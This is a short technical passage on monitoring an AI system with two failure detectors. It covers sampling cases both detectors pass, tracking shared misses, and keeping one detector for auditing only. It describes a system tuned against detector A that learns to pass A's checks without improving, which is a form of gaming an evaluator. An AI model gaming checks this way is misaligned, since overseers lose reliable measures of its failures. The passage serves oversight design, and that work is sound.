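The random sample of both-pass cases gives the most direct warning that tuning has produced new failures both detectors pass, because more failures will turn up in the sample. If shared misses rose from 68 to 136, the chance that the normal plan accepts the lot would fall from 29% to about 1%. In the tuning example, however, shared misses stay at 68, so the sample would show no rise. The operator should therefore also track estimated shared misses as a share of all failures.

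An increase in failures that only B catches is another warning, provided developers have not tuned the system against B. It suggests that the system has learned to pass A's checks without getting better, as the panel's rejections revealed in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Developers lose this signal once they also tune against B, so it is worth keeping one detector for auditing only. They can still use failures from the random sample to improve the system, but the operator must then draw a fresh sample from the new version's outputs to measure the remaining failures.
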